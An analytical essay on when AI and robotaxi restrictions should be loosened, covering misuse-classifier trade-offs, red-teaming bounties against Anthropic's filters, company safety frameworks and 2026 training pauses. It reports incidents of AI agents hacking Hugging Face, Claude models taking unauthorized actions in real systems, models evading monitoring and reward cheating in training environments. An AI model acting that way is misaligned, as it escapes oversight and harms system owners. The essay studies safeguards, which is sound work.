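California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

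The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence about how a car behaves when the police close a freeway, just as 250 renewals of common medicines are weak evidence about renewals of a rare one. California also limited the harm from a possible false alarm by restricting the cars only in the setting where they had failed.

The state's general rule is that the DMV can lift a suspension once it has verified that the company corrected the deficiencies that caused it. If the same standard applies to the freeway ban, Waymo has to show that its cars now recognise closed roads and obey officers holding back traffic. The rule doesn't specify a number of miles or a crash rate, so the DMV has a lot of discretion over how much proof is enough. A mileage target would be awkward because cars barred from freeways can't build up driverless miles on them.

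A company can shut down before it meets an open-ended criterion like this. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for getting the permits back but no date. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

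### Test releases followed by approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, makes a general case for this sort of staged release. In its model, developers create algorithms that may harm society in ways that are hard to predict. A regulator can have the developer release an algorithm to a small group first, and approve a wide release only if the results are good enough.

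The reasoning resembles the option value of waiting, except that the trial itself produces the information. In the earlier example, a model has a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it to everyone has an expected loss of 0.5C, where C is the loss from restricting a harmless model. Suppose instead that 1% of users try it for a year, that this reveals any danger, and that delaying access for everyone else causes a loss of about 0.1C. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the trial's expected harm is 0.005C, and the total expected loss is about 0.105C.

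Guerreiro and his co-authors find that neither approval nor mandatory testing alone produces the best result for society, because a developer who doesn't pay for the harm an algorithm causes still has a reason to take too much risk when designing it. When tests are cheap, requiring them and making developers liable for harm comes close to the best result, even if the developer can't pay for all the damage. Similarly, Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

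The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a small trial can do only a little harm. If a single user could cause the whole disaster, for example by using the model to start an epidemic, restricting the trial to 1% of users might hardly reduce the risk. In the worst case, the expected loss from the trial is 0.5C plus whatever is lost by the delay, which is worse than releasing the model to everyone at once.

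### Catastrophes too rare to test for

Counting clean cases also fails when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million years would take about three million years without one, roughly ten times as long as our species has existed. Even for a limit of once in a thousand years, it would take 3,000 years without one.

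Waymo gathers safety data faster by running thousands of cars at once, which works because one crash doesn't end the trial for the rest. We can't measure the risk of an AI catastrophe this way because we have only one world to observe.

A regulator could instead count the smaller failures that tend to come before large ones. American drivers cause about 70 injuries for every death, so a large fall in injuries is decent evidence that deaths will fall too. For AI, the smaller failures might be a model evading its monitoring or helping someone with part of a dangerous plan. But the ratio for cars comes from millions of crashes, and AI catastrophes have no such record. A regulator who counted a hundred small AI failures would have to guess how close they had come to a catastrophe.

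## Misuse filters on AI models: measuring the cost of a stricter setting

A developer can't observe how often its model would cause a catastrophe, but it can pay people to attack the model's misuse filter and count how often they get through. The filter is usually a separate, smaller AI system, called a classifier, that scores requests and answers for danger. The system blocks any that score above a cut-off. A stricter cut-off lets through fewer dangerous requests and answers but blocks more harmless ones. Developers can measure both effects, at least roughly, so filters are one of the few AI restrictions with usable data on how much harmless use another step of tightening would block.

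### What Anthropic measured

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built under its safety framework. The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. An AI model writes examples of each kind, and the classifiers learn from them. One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as the protected model writes it, and can cut it off partway.

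The paper's best-known results come from two different systems. The first was a prototype. 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it, with bounties of up to $15,000. They had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unfiltered model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot close to useless.

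The second system covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested it with automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Wrongful refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so the effect on chemists is larger than the average.

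Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each safeguard adds. In a sample of the prototype's attacks, about 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training alone. Adding a request classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The answer classifier therefore stopped about an eighth as many attacks as the request classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. A "serious weakness" here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

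| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system starts with a "linear probe", a simple calculation on the signals inside the main model. It takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced those signals. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more thorough classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on similar filters for Google's models, cites several other groups that have used probes as a first check.

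The final system adds less than 1% to computing, a large reduction if the older system added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured. The improvement in the refusal rate is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older system's rate in their own table is 0.073%.

The evidence for better protection is also weaker than the table suggests. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. If the final system were exactly as weak as the older one, that many attempts would still turn up one or no serious weaknesses about 12% of the time. Anthropic's evidence that the filter got stronger is therefore less convincing than its evidence that the filter became cheaper to run, which is solid.

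### When one more blocked attack costs too much

The following numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous. Refusing a harmless request costs $1 on average, because the user can often rephrase it or ask a weaker model. Letting a dangerous request through costs $100,000 on average, because most lead to nothing but a few contribute to something terrible. Harmless requests have an average danger score of 0 and dangerous ones an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1.

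| Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests blocked, out of 100 | Extra refusals for each extra attack blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 61 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 82 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 95 | 67,000 |
| 10% | 99.7 | 2.1 million |

If each refusal costs $1, the last column also gives the cost in dollars of blocking one more attack. Moving from 0.1% to 1% is worth it at $67,000 per attack, but moving from 1% to 10% costs $2.1 million per attack, which is too much. Even at the 1% setting, only about one blocked request in 10,500 is dangerous, because harmless requests are so much more common.

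Applying the two-error rule to each request gives the exact stopping point. With these numbers, the cut-off score is about 2.6. At that score, the filter refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and blocks 92% of dangerous ones.

Nobody knows the cost of a miss to within a factor of ten, or probably even a hundred, so the next table varies it by a factor of 1,000. The last column assumes a better classifier, which gives dangerous requests an average score of 5 instead of 4.

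| Cost of a miss | Best setting | Best setting with the better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Refuse 0.08%, block 80% | Refuse 0.03%, block 94% |
| $100,000 | Refuse 0.5%, block 92% | Refuse 0.15%, block 98% |
| $10 million | Refuse 7.7%, block 99.5% | Refuse 2.1%, block 99.8% |

Two people who disagree only about the cost of a miss could therefore want filters whose refusal rates differ by a factor of about 95. They would still disagree with the better classifier, but whoever lost the argument would lose less. Someone who thinks a miss costs $10,000 would face a refusal rate of at most 2.1%, instead of 7.7%. The better classifier also changes the point at which further tightening is no longer worthwhile, because the setting in each row now blocks more attacks with fewer refusals.

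Sharma and colleagues capped wrongful refusals, for instance at an extra 0.5% on one set of multi-turn conversations, and then chose the cut-offs that blocked the most attacks. This method is practical because it avoids putting a price on a missed attack, but the cap still implies one. In the example, a 0.5% cap is right if a miss costs $100,000. If a miss costs $10 million, the best setting refuses 7.7%, so the cap is far too low.

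The example also treats each request as separate, but real attackers can keep trying. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. But a complicated weapon takes many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row. This is why Anthropic's testers look for a single method that works on nearly every question.

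A scale for the severity of a miss would help in deciding how many false refusals are worth accepting to prevent it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each successful bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale ranks misses but doesn't convert the ranking into an acceptable number of false refusals.

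### How Anthropic tightened and loosened Fable's filters

Anthropic changed the filters on its Fable models several times in 2026. When a filter blocks a request, a less capable model from the company's Opus series answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the 9 June launch announcement, says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

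| Change | Effect on blocking | What Anthropic said about misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June: stricter cybersecurity filter | More harmless coding requests flagged | Blocks one reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August: looser biology filter | Biology blocks down about 85% | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
| Fable 5.1: looser cybersecurity filter | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session | Testing, some of it external, found no critical-severity bypass |
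| 9 November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Safeguards as robust as before |

The June tightening is hard to justify by its marginal benefit. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Blocking the technique therefore removed very little risk, and it caused false alarms for programmers. The tightening probably benefited Anthropic more by helping to end the export controls, which the government lifted the same day.

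The biology filter had much more room to loosen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. The blocked queries included a wide "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier.

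That order of events is sensible, but the published evidence mostly concerns false alarms. An 85% fall in blocks could come from a classifier that separates harmless and dangerous requests better, from a looser cut-off, or from both. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what share of the same set of attacks was blocked before and after the change. Anthropic published such figures for its classifiers in 2025 and 2026, so it can evidently produce them.

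Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes some of the 60% reduction to a policy change that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The claim about Fable 5.2 has less support. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and that Anthropic calls the safeguards as robust as the previous ones. If the August and November reductions compound, biology blocks have fallen by about 91% since June.

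None of these announcements gives a number that would justify loosening the filters again or reversing the last loosening. Anthropic seems to decide by whether its researchers are satisfied.

### What wrongful blocking costs

Complaints about Claude Fable 5's filters are mostly anecdotes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

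Anthropic conceded in August that Fable wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Later that month, when it announced more support for scientists, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus models for now. It didn't estimate how much this delays research, which is the figure a stopping rule would need most.

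Benchmarks give a partial measure of what users lose to a stricter filter. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores. Some of the gap may be chance, but it is a rough estimate of how much the filter reduces performance for a programmer whose work looks suspicious. After a false refusal, the user usually still gets an answer, but a worse one.

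### Looser filters for vetted users

A developer can avoid part of the trade-off by using different cut-offs for different people. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology filters. Organisations that do cyber defence or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

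In the worked example, vetting that makes dangerous requests 100 times rarer has the same effect on the best cut-off as making a miss 100 times cheaper. If a miss costs $10 million, the filter should refuse 7.7% of harmless requests from the public but only 0.5% of those from vetted users. A refusal surely costs a professional more than $1, which further strengthens the case for loosening.

Vetted users seem to get something valuable. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery figures. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%.

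The main danger is that an attacker who passes the vetting, or steals a vetted user's login, may be far more capable than the average misuser. Each miss would then do more harm, which could cancel the benefit of having fewer misses. Vetting also excludes people for reasons unrelated to risk. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use it, so an equally careful laboratory in Europe had to wait.

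Anthropic has also loosened access for some tasks without giving people the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns only a list of vulnerabilities and suggested patches. The customer can't ask it to write an exploit. This lets Anthropic reach companies it hasn't vetted individually, but it works only when someone can specify the useful output in advance, which a biologist exploring a new disease often can't do.

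## Company safety frameworks: when safeguards may be lowered or a pause may end

Anthropic built its misuse filters because its Responsible Scaling Policy required them. The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, was a voluntary framework of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

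The policy also covered the possibility that models would improve faster than safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Training could resume once the safeguards were in place. This condition for ending a pause was much more definite than the one in the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

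If-then rules are attractive under deep uncertainty because people can use them without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 can still agree on whether a model passed a test and whether a filter works. They must still accept the threshold and the safeguards attached to it, and someone who thinks the danger starts earlier will want a different rule.

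### Ways out of the safeguards

Anthropic could end a pause once it met the required safeguards, but it was less clear when it could lift the safeguards themselves. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless scaling and AI could help prevent it. The October 2024 version had an exception that was more likely to apply. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge that total risk and press the US government to regulate.

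Anthropic could use either exit without finding that a model was less dangerous than it had feared. It came closest to a rule based on such a finding in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. It spent the following months strengthening them instead.

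Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to keep protections against biological and chemical misuse that are "equally or more robust" over time. Robustness here means how hard the safeguards are to get around, so Anthropic could loosen its biology filter in August 2026 and still say it was keeping to the policy. But the policy makes no exception for tests showing that the original danger had been exaggerated, so the company would have to amend it before accepting weaker protection.

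### How Anthropic loosened its policy

Anthropic records every change to the policy and usually gives a reason. These are the main changes that loosened it.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help triggers more testing, and no longer ASL-3 | At the level first chosen, this ability doesn't require ASL-3 |
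| October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months, instead of every three | Teams were testing often at the expense of testing well |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security needn't stop sophisticated insiders, or any insider working for a state | Misusers are more likely to trick a model than to steal it, and few employees could steal it |
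| February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead |

A good stopping rule should allow some of these changes. If a model that can copy itself isn't dangerous enough to need ASL-3, requiring it would be a false alarm. Anthropic also tightened the policy over the same period, for instance by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

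The security change of May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it activated ASL-3 and had to meet it. Its reasoning about insiders may well be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether a company relaxed a requirement because the threat is small or because it was about to miss the deadline.

Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. One round of evaluations was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Another set of tests was not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

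Anthropic's procedure for changing the policy is also weaker than NIH's, which required public notice and an open meeting before its DNA rules could change. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The public may first see the new text on the day it takes effect.

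### The zone of ambiguity

The if-then design relied on Anthropic being able to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, which it often couldn't do in biology. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

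A test that is useful while models fail it becomes close to useless once nearly all of them pass. Suppose a dangerous model passes a biology quiz 99% of the time, and a model that knows a lot of biology but couldn't help anyone build a weapon passes 90% of the time. If a model is equally likely to be either kind before the quiz, failing lowers the probability that it is dangerous to 9%, but passing raises it only to 52%.

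Slower tests are better, but their results arrive late. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial whose results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. This delay also makes it harder to loosen safeguards than to keep them. If a trial shows that last year's model was dangerous, this year's stronger model probably is too, but a finding that the older model was harmless is little evidence about the new one. That finding would at most let Anthropic remove safeguards from the older model, which most customers would already have stopped using.

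Anthropic chose to risk a false alarm in this situation, which was sensible because its filters were little burden by then. OpenAI did the same in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. However, Anthropic found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act.

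### Dropping the promise to pause

A second problem with the old rule was that a "temporary" pause might have lasted indefinitely. SL5, RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls SL5 "currently not possible" and says it will probably require help from national security agencies. If a future ASL had demanded similar security, one company could not have met it alone.

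Anthropic decided against defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to guarantee compliance, because that would undermine the policy's purpose. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, instead separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For the most demanding thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

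A "strong argument" is also harder to check than a list of required controls. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, and would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

### Delay that depends on rivals

Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay in certain situations involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

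| Situation | Anthropic's duty | When a delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until it at least matches their overall risk reduction | It matches them |
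| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No delay required |

Under the first rule, Anthropic may resume work once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead over its competitors, even if it has learned nothing reassuring about its model. The policy doesn't define a significant lead and leaves the judgment to Anthropic. A company that wants to resume will tend to believe rumours that its rivals are catching up.

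The rule may also seldom apply, because clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" catch up must be rare in a close race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing down, but in a paragraph on Anthropic's own delay he writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

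The second rule fails if even one competitor lacks strong safety measures. If there are five competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of having such measures, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they all do, and most of that evidence would have to be about unreleased models at other companies.

Neither rule requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is arguably both the most dangerous situation and the most likely one. The policy says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company.

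### Rewriting the threshold for automated research

These rules depend on a threshold for AI research that Anthropic added in October 2024 and has reworded several times. In March 2025 the company split it into a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of its policy, released two weeks later, had no entry-level threshold.

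Version 3.0 described the acceleration as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, version 3.1 specified the first, which is usually harder to achieve because doubling researchers' output needn't double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for a factor of 81.

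Version 3.4, in July, dealt with a subtler case, in which the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools but stays the same with them. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold isn't met, because progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic argues that progress in such a case might continue steadily, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. The company acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

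Both clarifications made the threshold harder to reach than it would have been under a broad reading of version 3.0. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, based on what it expected from future models. The rewording looks convenient for Anthropic, whose own models were approaching the threshold, but if it was an attempt to avoid the threshold, it worked for only about four months. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

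### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, depend on what other companies do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds, with safeguards for each. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

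These conditions are better than those in Anthropic's rule about its lead, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used the clause. But the least careful developer's safeguards can still determine how low OpenAI's may go. If a rival's filter stops 50% of attacks, OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 95% to 60% and remain "more protective". The main check is the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

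The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a vaguer clause. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them, so Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reasoning is fair for weight security, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's. It is weaker for a filter that stops a company's customers from getting help with a weapon, at least until an equally capable model is available elsewhere.

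Both companies describe how a model enters a dangerous category in far more detail than how it could leave one. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, did let good safeguards lower a model's classification, although removing them would raise it again. It scored each model before and after safeguards, and OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version replaced these scores with thresholds based on capability.

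In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category under its framework and left it to its usage policies and other rules. Its new criteria for tracked risks included that the harm be severe, measurable and either sudden or irreversible. A developer can use such criteria to stop tracking a type of risk, but not to decide whether to lower safeguards on a particular model that has turned out to be less capable than it thought.

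### Whether a company can bind itself

Critics object that Anthropic's policy was never a binding precommitment, because the company could remove any duty that became inconvenient. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls version 3.0 the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government and says it leaves "no commitments, only statements of intent". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, accepts part of the premise, noting that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

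The record supports the critics on the most important promise, the duty to pause. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it dropped this duty before a pause could become a heavy burden. But the policy did affect what the company built. Anthropic developed its classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and applied them to Opus 4 even though it could have used the ambiguous tests as an excuse to wait. Thezvi also thinks these softly binding commitments had been very good for safety. The policy seems to have worked where complying was not too burdensome, and Anthropic itself says the cost of ASL-3 was reasonable.

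In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. I think GovAI is right to prefer honesty, though a policy with fewer duties still restrains a company less, even if it is honest.

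Anthropic says in its defence that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown needs several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic argued that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

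Whether this defence works depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of being first to build a very dangerous kind of AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is first and 30% if a careless rival is first. The total risk is 18%. Now suppose a pause would let the careful company halve its own risk to 5%, but would also lower its chance of being first.

| Careful company's chance of being first after a pause | Total risk if a careless rival's risk is 30% | Total risk if it is 12% |
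|---|---|---|
| No pause (60%) | 18% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 25% | 10.6% |

If rivals are much more dangerous, the pause is worthwhile only if the company still has at least a 48% chance of being first. If they are only slightly more dangerous, the company can give up most of its lead and still reduce the total risk. The argument is therefore a good one against a long pause by a company that is far more careful than its rivals, but not against every unilateral delay. Any company that overrates its own caution could also use the argument to justify continuing.

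The example also leaves out how a pause might influence rivals. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that its good practices put pressure on other companies to copy them. If so, some might copy a pause too.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused parts of their work in 2026, which provides some evidence about these arguments. Much of the paused work involved reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describe most of the pauses and what allowed the work to resume.

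| What paused | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments, April | About a month | Overhaul of the system, with a new certification for each repaired environment |
| Anthropic: the usual work of about 150 product engineers | Until early summer for most | "Strict exit criteria" for each team |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, summer | Several weeks, longer for some | A new automatic monitor, and a manual review or improved monitor for the rest |
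| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | "More evidence of alignment" |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | Anthropic is "satisfied" with its progress |

The companies set fairly concrete conditions for the narrow pauses. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated each only after fixing it. The published conditions are vague for the two pauses that mattered most to developing stronger models. An engineer can verify that a monitor is running, but there is no agreed measure of how much evidence of alignment is enough.

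Anthropic can write a precise test for a broader goal when it has a benchmark. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal from February to find ways around its own filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The company compared its results with theirs, declared the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from its list of goals 13 days later. A similar test for alignment would be harder to write, because alignment has no benchmark equivalent to the bug bounty.

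OpenAI's summer pauses followed an incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. The 2025 framework's guideline for Critical capabilities was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but continued others under its strictest security. This was the first time the guideline mattered, and OpenAI's response fits it only if OpenAI thought those controls were adequate or that the guideline doesn't yet apply to a model that "may" be Critical.

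OpenAI also adopted a much narrower if-then rule that is easier to apply. When its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

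Competition didn't prevent any of these pauses. In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had resumed most of that activity. So two close rivals slowed down in the same summer without a formal agreement. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's argument, since both were responding to similar incidents and most of the pauses lasted weeks.

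The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to improve weight security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its duty to pause, partly because of competitors, but it now delayed voluntarily while they kept working. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't see the delay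 as a disaster.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying the company could extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A review date is useful, but the decision depends on whether Anthropic itself is satisfied, as it did when the company loosened its filters. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't describe what would convince it.

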